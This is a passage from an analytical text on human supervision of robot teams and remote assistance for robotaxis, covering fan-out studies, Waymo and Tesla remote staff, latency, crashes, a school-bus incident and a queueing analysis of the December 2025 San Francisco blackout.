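If supervisors overlook robots or attend to them in a poor order, a computer might choose which robot they attend to next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tried this with a simulated search in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*. The operator had eight minutes to send robots into a building, collect up to 22 objects and get every robot out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, which stood in for searching a video image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

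Sixteen people first did this task with teams of two, four, six and eight robots. The average number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots lost rose steadily with team size. Scores were best with four to six robots. Operators with eight robots could have left two outside, but only three people did. The others typically sent in more robots than they could use and spent the last minute trying to get them out.

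Crandall and colleagues then built a computer model from records of how long operators took to choose a robot, how long each interaction lasted and how robots fared between interactions. They used it to search for a better order for operators to attend to the robots' needs. Robots could need the operator for four things, such as a destination or help picking up an object. Four needs can be ranked in 24 ways, and the ranking could change in each of eight minutes, so there were 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible schedules. The best schedule they found gave low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes. The model predicted that operators with eight robots would score nearly three points more by following it.

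Twelve new people tested the schedule, each supervising eight robots in three modes. In Manual mode, they chose robots themselves. In Guided mode, the software highlighted the robots that the schedule recommended. In Auto mode, they clicked "Next" and the software chose the robot.

| | Manual | Guided | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the schedule | about 50% | about 60% | over 95% |
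| Extra interaction time in Auto, compared with this mode | 1.6 s | 1.0 s | – |

Auto mode did not produce the predicted gain. Average scores were slightly higher in Manual and Guided modes, though the differences were not significant (p = 0.61). The extra 1.6 seconds of interaction time explain part of this. A person who clicks "Next" first has to find out which robot she has and what it needs, which someone who picks a robot herself usually already knows. When Crandall and colleagues put the longer interactions into the model, its predictions agreed with the scores.

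A computer upgrade between the two studies made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15. Largely for this reason, the model's first predictions did not match the results of the second study, and the researchers had to enter the new search times before they could judge the model's accuracy. The schedule was still the best that the model could find, but the model's results also indicated that people much faster or slower than average at the map search should follow a different one, which supervisors can't do if their schedule is fixed.

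Participants rated Auto mode's workload lower than that of the other two modes, but eight of the 12 liked it least, often because they could not go to a robot they wanted to help. Eight preferred Guided mode. Several said its highlighting drew their attention to robots they might have missed, though most participants did not think the recommendations were ideal or important.

Crandall and colleagues conclude that models which dictate where an operator should look are likely to fail, but twelve people are too few to establish that. The statistical test also treated the 36 missions as if each had been done by a different person, so it may have missed a real difference that comparing each person's own three scores would have found. The experiment does support giving operators advice rather than orders, since Guided mode had no measurable drawback and people liked it.

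Advice can also do harm, as it did with Cummings and Mitchell's active display. Operators fixated on its warnings of busy periods and kept trying to perfect the schedule. Its suggestions sometimes solved one conflict by creating another. Operators failed to notice drones that needed immediate help, and long queues formed late in the session. Advice probably helps most when it points to a robot that needs attention now and takes only a glance to understand.

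The order in which robots get help can matter a great deal if the supervisor follows it. In Mau and Dolan's *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, simulated robots surveyed an area much faster when the schedule prioritized jobs that would let robots return to working alone sooner, rather than taking jobs in order of arrival. But the schedule of Crandall and colleagues had also looked good in simulation, so this gain may not carry over to real supervisors. Choosing which robot to help becomes a larger problem when several people share a fleet, and the Fleet-DAgger algorithms address that case.

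### Where the formula fails

The formula treats robots as independent. Crandall and colleagues' 2005 study tested this by measuring 13 people's performance with individual robots and using the results to predict how quickly 24 other people would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, teams that relied mainly on junction-by-junction directions finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any target, so people spread the robots out, waited for a target to appear near one of them and ignored the others.

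Dependence between robots made supervision easier in that experiment, but can also make it harder. If two robots have to carry a bed together, a problem with one stops both, and the supervisor has to understand what both are doing before she can fix either. Wong and Seet report that researchers expect the supervisor's workload to grow exponentially with team size when she has to coordinate the robots.

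When a robot's performance declines gradually, its neglect time depends on the lowest performance the designer will accept. Suppose performance falls by half a percentage point for every second of neglect, and each interaction takes 20 seconds. If the designer accepts 50% of full performance, the neglect time is 100 seconds and the fan-out is 6. If the designer requires 80%, the neglect time is 40 seconds and the fan-out is 3. A claim that one person can run six robots therefore means little without the minimum performance it assumes.

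The number of robots a person controls can also be a misleading measure of how much work gets done. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo measured fan-out directly by counting every 30 seconds how many simulated robots each person was controlling. With six bomb-detecting robots available, people working alone used 3.47 on average, while people working in pairs used 2.19 each. The number of bombs found per person was also lower in pairs, at 3.56 compared with 5. Because this difference was not statistically significant, Whetten and colleagues conclude that lower fan-out need not mean lower performance, but with only eight single operators and eight pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. There is stronger evidence that working in pairs lightened the workload. In a harder version with 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42% more of the questions from a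 simulated commander and reported less mental effort.

Whetten and colleagues report that ratios in earlier research range from two or three operators per robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. The highest robot-to-operator ratios depend on robots that navigate and handle their equipment largely by themselves. Drone swarms are harder to compare because one command can direct the whole group. The dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) criticises existing fan-out models for covering only interaction with one robot at a time. A swarm can also need time to settle after a command, so leaving it alone for a while may improve its performance.

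*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the supervisor thinks it can. If a robot can work alone for 100 seconds but the supervisor checks on it after 40 because she expects trouble, she can supervise only three robots under the original formula, instead of six. If she expects it to last 150 seconds, the robot is in trouble for 50 seconds before she returns. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could supervise. They also showed with their own model that the shortfall grows as the supervisor's estimate moves further from the robot's real ability.

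Mau and Dolan had found the opposite in simulation, where the largest workable team was always at least equal to fan-out. The results may be compatible. A team can exceed fan-out if its robots can wait their turn, because waiting spreads their requests over a longer period. A real supervisor can lose that advantage by checking on robots that don't need help, and both CSIRO operators said afterwards that they had underestimated their robots.

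## Remote staff behind Waymo and Tesla robotaxis

In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had about 70 people on duty at a time to help some 3,000 robotaxis, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for every 43 cars, while the CSIRO operators had three or four robots each. Waymo's assistants can cover so many cars because they don't watch them. Each car drives itself and sends a question when its software finds a situation ambiguous. Tesla's robotaxis also call for help, but Tesla lets its remote staff drive the car if nothing else works.

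Most of the public details come from a single inquiry. On 3 February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent questions about remote staff to Waymo, Tesla, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox. Their replies are good evidence of how the companies intend remote help to work, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because each company chose what to leave out.

### Advice and remote driving

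Remote assistants advise a vehicle but don't drive it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

Waymo's letter describes the same arrangement for cars. When a car's software sends a request, Waymo's system assigns it to an available assistant certified for that type of request. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean, while others require a path around an obstacle. After answering, the assistant becomes available for another request. The car's software remains in control and can reject the answer. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking an assistant's suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path.

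Waymo says its remote staff answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before the answer arrives. It also says the software sends requests even when it could confidently proceed. A request is therefore often a check on a decision the software could make alone, and it causes no delay if the car doesn't have to wait for the answer.

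Tesla's remote staff also work from a queue of requests. According to Tesla's letter, they can advise the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems, or "nudge" it a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. If all of that fails, an operator can drive the car directly. The car has to be stationary first, the software checks the quality of the connection, and the speed limit is 10 miles an hour. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or a Tesla employee to reach it.

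Waymo says its staff have never driven a car remotely. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder. A specially trained assistant can use it to prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | No | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
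| Sites | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Staff on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed |
| Driving licence | Required, but a Philippine one is enough for staff there | US licence, held for at least three years |
| Median one-way latency | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from the Philippines | Not disclosed |
| How often staff help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

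About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo requires a clean driving record, drug tests and, for staff abroad, good English. It retrains everyone every six months, and an assistant who makes a mistake needs further training before returning to live work. A more experienced team, all in the United States, deals with collisions and the police.

The overseas sites have attracted the most political criticism. The Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the Department of Transportation to investigate them, citing road safety and situational awareness. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that it trains overseas staff in local American road rules. Its letter gives no error rates for staff in either country, so outsiders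 can't use it to judge whether that training is enough.

### How much work 70 people can do

Each supervisor in the fan-out studies had their own robots, but Waymo's assistants share one pool of requests, which makes waits much less common. If requests arrive at random and a lone supervisor is busy 70% of the time, 70% of requests would have to wait, according to standard queueing theory. With 70 equally busy assistants who can all answer any request, only about one request in 300 would have to wait.

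The real figure is probably higher, since not every assistant is certified for every type of request. It rises further when many cars need help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo's cars request guidance at a dead traffic light. To avoid overload, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary.

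Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help, and his office says all of them refused to answer. Waymo argues that competitors could use the figure to judge its engineering progress, and that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software because the software resolves most of them itself. Tesla cites trade secrets. May Mobility says that companies count remote help sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead.

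Markey's office argues that frequent human help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. The staffing figures aren't enough to determine how often people help the cars. Waymo's cars complete about 400,000 rides a week, and 70 assistants on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about one hour for every 34 rides. If a request takes an assistant 30 seconds, assistants would answer about 2.5 requests per ride if they were busy 70% of the time, but only about one request every six rides if they were busy 5% of the time. Both rates are compatible with what Waymo has published.

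The most useful figure would be the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did. Markey also asked for this, and Waymo withheld it. Waymo's objection to the raw count doesn't apply to this figure, which would leave out requests that the software resolved without help, but its other objection, that competitors would learn from the figure, still applies.

### Where the delay comes from

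In remote driving, every step between the camera and the car's response adds delay. A camera on the car takes a picture, and a computer in the car compresses it enough to send over a mobile connection. The network carries it to the operator's site, where another computer decodes and displays it. The operator has to notice what has changed, decide what to do and move a control. The command travels back over the network to the steering or brakes, which take a moment to respond, and the car continues as before until they do.

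Motional told Markey's office that information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from car to assistant and 80 milliseconds to travel back. The trip from the car probably takes longer because video contains far more data than a short command.

Waymo's latency figure of 250 milliseconds for the Philippines covers transmission in one direction only. The table shows how far a car travels in that time and in a full loop of 1.5 seconds, which assumes 250 milliseconds each way and one second for the operator to react. These distances don't include braking.

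| Speed | Distance in 250 ms | Distance in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 6.7 m |
| 30 mph | 3.4 m | 20.1 m |

The last column applies only when a person is driving. A Waymo car brakes for a pedestrian without human input, so a remote assistant's delay doesn't lengthen its stopping distance.

Waymo and Markey's office disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo says the route through the network affects it much more than the number of miles, since its American sites are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replies that Waymo's own figure for the Philippines is two-thirds higher. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the Philippines are roughly 11,000 kilometres from California, so a signal takes at least 55 milliseconds to cross. Distance therefore accounts for around half of the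 Philippines' extra 100 milliseconds, and the network for the rest.

For remote assistance, the extra 100 milliseconds hardly matter, because they add only 2% to the wait if a person needs five seconds to study a picture and answer. The picture is more likely to go out of date while the assistant studies it than while it crosses the Pacific, so the car has to check any suggested path against what its sensors detect at that moment.

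Latency matters much more for remote driving. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely, yet it gave no latency figure. Aurora gave none either, but its trucks don't allow remote driving, and they pull over safely if nobody answers a request. May Mobility reported a worst-case latency of 500 milliseconds, and Zoox reported 333 milliseconds.

Markey's office says a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues. A single threshold is hard to apply without knowing the car's speed, because in that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and 4 metres at 30. The office adds that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

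### Ways of coping with delay

The simplest remedy for delay is to drive slowly. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour, a car travels a third as far during a delay as it would at 30. But a slow car can block traffic, so driving slowly works better for a short recovery than for a whole journey.

Another remedy is to move and wait, as operators of remote arms did in the early laboratory experiments. Tesla's nudge command allows much the same with a car. The operator never steers a moving car from delayed video, but has to wait after each move. With a loop of 1.5 seconds, covering 20 metres in one-metre nudges adds about 30 seconds of waiting.

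A predictive display lets the operator keep driving despite the video delay. Software calculates where the car will be when the next command takes effect and draws that position over the delayed video, so the operator can steer from there. This works as long as the car's own movement is the main thing that changes, but the display can't show a child who stepped into the road after the camera captured the image.

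Waymo avoids the problem by having people give higher-level commands. An assistant who suggests a path around a parked lorry doesn't need to know the car's exact position at that instant, because the software follows the path and brakes if something gets in the way. This applies Sheridan's division of control for spacecraft to cars. However, the car may still be stuck if its software can't find a way to carry out the suggestion. Motional says it may then send someone out to the car, which causes the wait that Tesla wants to avoid.

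### Three crashes with Tesla's remote operators

Tesla's speed limit has made crashes by remote operators mild but hasn't prevented them. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three such crashes, based on Tesla's reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove up the kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator took over and hit a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

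The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A car had stopped on a dead-end street. During the attempt to get it out, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 miles an hour. Nobody was hurt. Electrek concludes that a person was driving, because Tesla listed the operator type as "remote". But the copy of the filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* lists the automated system as engaged and describes the car as "being supported remotely", which could also mean that the operator was sending nudges or a route.

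Latency is a poor explanation for the Houston crash, because a car at 2 miles an hour moves only about 20 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. Tesla described the stump as hidden, so the operator's view was probably the problem. A driver in the car could have got out to look. In the Austin crashes, the cars were moving about a metre every 250 milliseconds, so delay may have contributed, as may a poor view or a mistake.

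Electrek also notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because companies don't file crash reports for recoveries that go well. Three crashes would be a bad record for 30 recoveries but a fairly good one for 30,000, and Tesla doesn't publish the number of recoveries. Its service is small, however. Electrek cites a tracking site's count of about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston.

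Markey had asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla left that question out of its reply of 26 March 2026, although both Austin crashes had already happened. Tesla had reported the crashes to NHTSA, but it kept the descriptions confidential until May. Waymo also declined to answer. Motional said it had had no such events.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

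Waymo told Markey that its software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, but an incident in Austin exposed a gap in that protection. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and is still looking into the incident.

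Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt.

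The car was behaving correctly until a remote assistant gave it a false answer. Such an answer is harder for the car to check than a suggested path. If an assistant proposes a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But a question about whether a bus has its signals on arises because the software cannot classify them confidently, so the car has little evidence to contradict a wrong answer. Waiting needlessly behind a parked bus wastes a minute or so, while driving past children who are boarding could kill one. A designer could therefore require a second person to confirm a "No" before the car moves, although this would lengthen the wait.

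Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture because of high latency. The first is unlikely because the assistant worked in the US, and Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines. High latency is also unlikely, because Waymo's median latency for its American sites is 150 milliseconds and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered "No".

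The incident doesn't show that Waymo's cars would handle school buses better without human help. The Austin school district has reported several cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In its account, the NTSB doesn't state how many of the other cases involved a remote assistant.

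### Emergency calls for sleeping passengers

Remote staff also raise false alarms. When a passenger doesn't get out at the end of a ride, a taxi driver can shake them awake, but a remote assistant can only talk through the car's speakers and look through its interior camera. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require the assistant to call 911.

Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg report from July 2026. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local emergency medical service, said that only about 3% of these calls lead to a hospital trip. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack and send crews who may be needed elsewhere. One passenger in Los Angeles woke to find firefighters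 opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute ride had ended.

At 3%, crews attend about 32 people who don't need a hospital for every one who does. Some of those 32 calls may not be false alarms, since the person may still need treatment on the spot. Missing one emergency is very likely worse than sending 32 crews unnecessarily, so an assistant who can't wake a passenger is right to call.

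Giving the assistant more information is the better way to reduce false alarms. A sensor that detected breathing would let dispatchers send a smaller response, and might let the assistant keep trying to wake the passenger for longer. Waymo has limited reason to pay for such a sensor while the city pays for the crews. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says in the same report that a company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility.

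### Rules on remote operation

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office, so each company decides how much latency is safe and how many cars one person may help. Some narrower rules exist. Zoox told Markey that a California regulation covers training for remote staff, and that a federal exemption for its robotaxis expressly permits remote guidance and adds training and reporting requirements.

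Companies otherwise rely on a voluntary industry guide, which the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published in 2023. Under the guide, remote assistants may inform or advise a vehicle but may not drive it. Waymo says the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025 and confirmed that the programme follows the guide. The audit examined training and working practices and checked that Waymo's staff were not driving the cars. It doesn't show how often trained staff give wrong answers, and Waymo hasn't published that figure.

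The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has promised a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how much latency is acceptable and what companies must report. The reporting rules may matter most. The three Tesla cases came to light because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. A duty to report crashes would not have covered the wrong answer in Austin, because it did not lead to one.

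## The San Francisco blackout and the queue for human confirmation

Waymo's cars share a pool of about 70 remote assistants, which keeps waits short as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many cars needed help with the same problem at once.

### From the first dark signals to the suspension

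Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later. In some cases, the software also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, that a car waits until someone answers its request.

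The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, started parking cars or calling them back to depots, and resumed most of the service the next day.

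Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that fit the CPUC's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is nearly twice the number of cars in the area, so SFCTA probably confused stops with cars. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the number caused by unanswered requests is unknown.

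### The ambulance and the two fires

The city's fullest account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments. Fire department records list three incidents in which Waymo cars got in the way:

- At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it.
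- At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm, firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocked one of their units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

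Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine at 5:46 pm. The transport agency identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42 incidents, holding up one vehicle for 41 minutes.

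At a CPUC conference in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and agreed that a surge in requests had delayed both its remote assistants and its hotline. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

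Waymo has not confirmed the 40-minute delay. In its filing, the company declines to speculate about the experience of first responders and mentions two cars that responders had to move, while the city counts at least four such incidents. The city's records give exact times for the ambulance, but not the reason the car in its way had stopped. The city also concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the blackout.

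The substation incident happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so it doesn't fit Waymo's explanation well. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told the hearing that problems with driverless cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's account of a largely untroubled afternoon is therefore incomplete at best.

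### How a queue builds up

Four quantities describe a queue for human help: the arrival rate (requests per minute), the service time (how long one answer takes), the number of staff, and utilisation, the share of time that staff are busy:

utilisation = arrival rate × service time ÷ number of staff

Waymo hasn't published how long an answer takes, so this example uses an invented figure of 20 seconds. At that rate, seventy people can answer 70 × 3 = 210 requests a minute. The table applies standard queueing theory, assuming that requests arrive independently and that answer times vary randomly around 20 seconds.

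| Requests per minute | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 70% | 0.3% | almost none |
| 189 | 90% | 29% | 0.8 s |
| about 200 | 95% | 57% | 3 s |
| about 208 | 99% | 90% | 26 s |
| more than 210 | – | eventually all | keeps growing |

When utilisation rises from 90% to 99%, the number of requests grows by only a tenth, but the average wait becomes about 30 times as long. This happens because staff can only clear a backlog with their spare capacity. At 189 requests a minute, they can answer 21 more than arrive, so they clear a chance bunch of 20 extra requests in about a minute. At 208, they can answer only two more than arrive, so clearing the same bunch takes about ten minutes.

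The queue grows whenever more than 210 requests arrive per minute. If 300 arrive each minute, also an invented figure, the backlog grows by 90 a minute and reaches 900 after ten minutes. The last car in that queue waits 900 ÷ 210 minutes, or about four minutes and 17 seconds. If the surge lasts an hour, the wait reaches almost 26 minutes, even though demand exceeds capacity by only about 43%.

### Too few people, or something else

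A real queue of confirmation requests can't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request of the same kind. There were 829 cars in the area, so the blackout alone could not have produced the example's backlog of 900. If all 829 had sent requests at once, 70 people taking 20 seconds per answer would have answered them all in just under four minutes.

The 7,000 crossings also look manageable on these assumptions. Even if every crossing had needed a confirmation, 70 people could have answered them all in about 33 minutes, and the cars made those crossings over many hours.

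A flood of quick questions to 70 people therefore can't explain how a car could block an ambulance for most of an hour. Answers may have taken much longer than 20 seconds, since a crowded intersection without lights is hard to judge remotely. At two minutes each, 7,000 confirmations would have taken the team three hours and 20 minutes. Fewer than 70 people may also have been available, because the same staff serve Waymo's other cities.

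In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculates that the company may also have been bad at ranking, assigning and reassigning requests, which can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also suggests that the cars' software may have rejected the assistants' recommendations.

Lost connections could also explain the delays. The outage knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that can't reach anyone waits no matter how many people are on duty. Waymo doesn't mention lost connections in its filing. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations unless Waymo publishes how long requests waited and how long each took to answer.

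Smith also noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are in a line and an assistant clears the four at the back, none of them can move until someone clears the one at the front. He thinks this is hard to resolve when a company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. Answering requests in order of arrival, or by how urgent each looks on its own, can use up assistants' limited time on cars that are still blocked.

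Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began having problems. He is probably right that better management would have prevented most of the trouble. But Waymo had also designed its software to hold a car at an intersection until a person answered, and without that rule a slow answer would have mattered much less.

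### Staffing for requests with a common cause

When requests arrive independently, they rarely bunch together by much, so a modest number of spare assistants can cover the peaks. At 147 requests a minute and 20 seconds each, assistants are handling an average of 49 requests at any moment. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about its square root, 7, so 70 assistants leave a margin of three times the usual variation. If the fleet doubles, the average rises to 98 but the usual variation rises only to about 10, so the same margin takes about 128 assistants rather than 140.

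A blackout removes this saving, because the number of simultaneous requests depends on how many cars are in the area. If 829 cars request confirmation at once and each request takes 20 seconds to answer, a company needs 277 people to answer them all within a minute. Twice as many cars would require twice as many people, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Published staffing models reach very different conclusions depending on whether they assume many simultaneous requests for help. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Beyond safety drivers* that one remote operator could replace 14,840 human drivers if driverless vehicles made up 10% of traffic. That ratio can hold only if very few vehicles need help at the same time. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied simultaneous requests in *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches*, with autonomous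 vehicles as one example. They found that the reserve of staff has to grow in direct proportion to the number of simultaneous requests, without the usual savings from scale.

Waymo's ratio of one assistant to 43 cars may therefore provide more assistants than needed on normal days and far too few during a blackout, and fan-out figures have the same weakness.

### Fewer questions, and the risk that remains

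Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request confirmation. It says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it began operating and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there treat the traffic lights as probably out and can proceed "more decisively". William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had similarly argued in the report carried by Mass Transit that the cars could have resolved the jams if they hadn't needed the extra check.

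The argument for this change is that each human confirmation prevents fewer mistakes during a blackout. Suppose that on a normal day, half of the signals the software classifies as dark are working but hidden by glare or a lorry. A person who checks them then prevents many mistakes. In a marked region, perhaps only one in 100 of these signals is working, so 99 out of 100 checks confirm the software's classification.

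Over 7,000 crossings, however, one in 100 would still mean 70 working signals treated as dead. A car that mistakes a red light for a dead one may drive into cross traffic that has a green light. Signals also come back on before anyone updates the map, and police officers were directing traffic at some intersections that evening. By letting cars go without asking for confirmation, Waymo accepts that they will make some mistakes an assistant would have caught. Every car runs the same software, so a flaw in how it judges dark signals could affect the whole fleet at once.

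The size of this risk depends on how often assistants correctly answered "no", which Waymo hasn't published. If it was once in 10,000 confirmations, dropping most confirmation requests was easily worth it, but at one in 50 the company would have reduced traffic jams by creating a serious danger of collisions.

### Other ways to shorten the queue

Marking a region also lets one person answer for many cars. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that in a regional outage the company can now send an instruction to the whole fleet, so that cars "don't even need to reach out", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The instruction can inform every car that the power is out, but each car still has to determine alone, or ask a person, whether a cyclist is about to cross in front of it. A wrong instruction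 would reach every car, so a second person should probably check it before the company sends it.

Reserve staff would let companies keep checking each request individually. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. In the invented example, 100 people could keep up with 300 requests a minute from the start. If the 30 reserves among them arrived ten minutes late, 900 requests would already be waiting. The full 100 could stop the queue from growing but couldn't shrink it. With 115 people, clearing it would take another 20 minutes.

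How quickly Waymo responds therefore matters as much as how many assistants it has in reserve. The company has added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. At the hearing, Jain said that Waymo can add assistants as demand rises, but Cooper gave no figure for additional staff, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

A car could also wait somewhere less harmful. Smith says a vehicle that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't deserve the industry's "level 4" label, which implies that it can reach a safe state without human help. If a car pulls over before it requests confirmation, a late answer delays the passenger but doesn't leave the car blocking an ambulance. But free kerb space is rare in gridlock, so the software would have to decide to pull over while there was still room.

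Early withdrawal of the fleet, which Koopman favoured, would reduce requests for confirmation, since parked cars send none. Waymo's protocol was to let passengers finish their trips, and PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Withdrawal also takes time. Cars on their way to a depot still have to cross dark intersections, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. Stopping at 3 pm would have cost Waymo two or three hours of fares and stranded some passengers during a blackout. That seems minor compared with what followed, but stopping early would also mean losing fares and stranding passengers in outages that turn out to be brief.

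If a company can use only one of these measures, marking the region is probably the best choice, because it takes effect at once and becomes no harder as the fleet grows. But it does little in emergencies that nobody foresaw when writing the instruction. Safe stopping places and early withdrawal are more useful then, because neither requires anyone to understand what has gone wrong.

### The Fourth of July and the new rules

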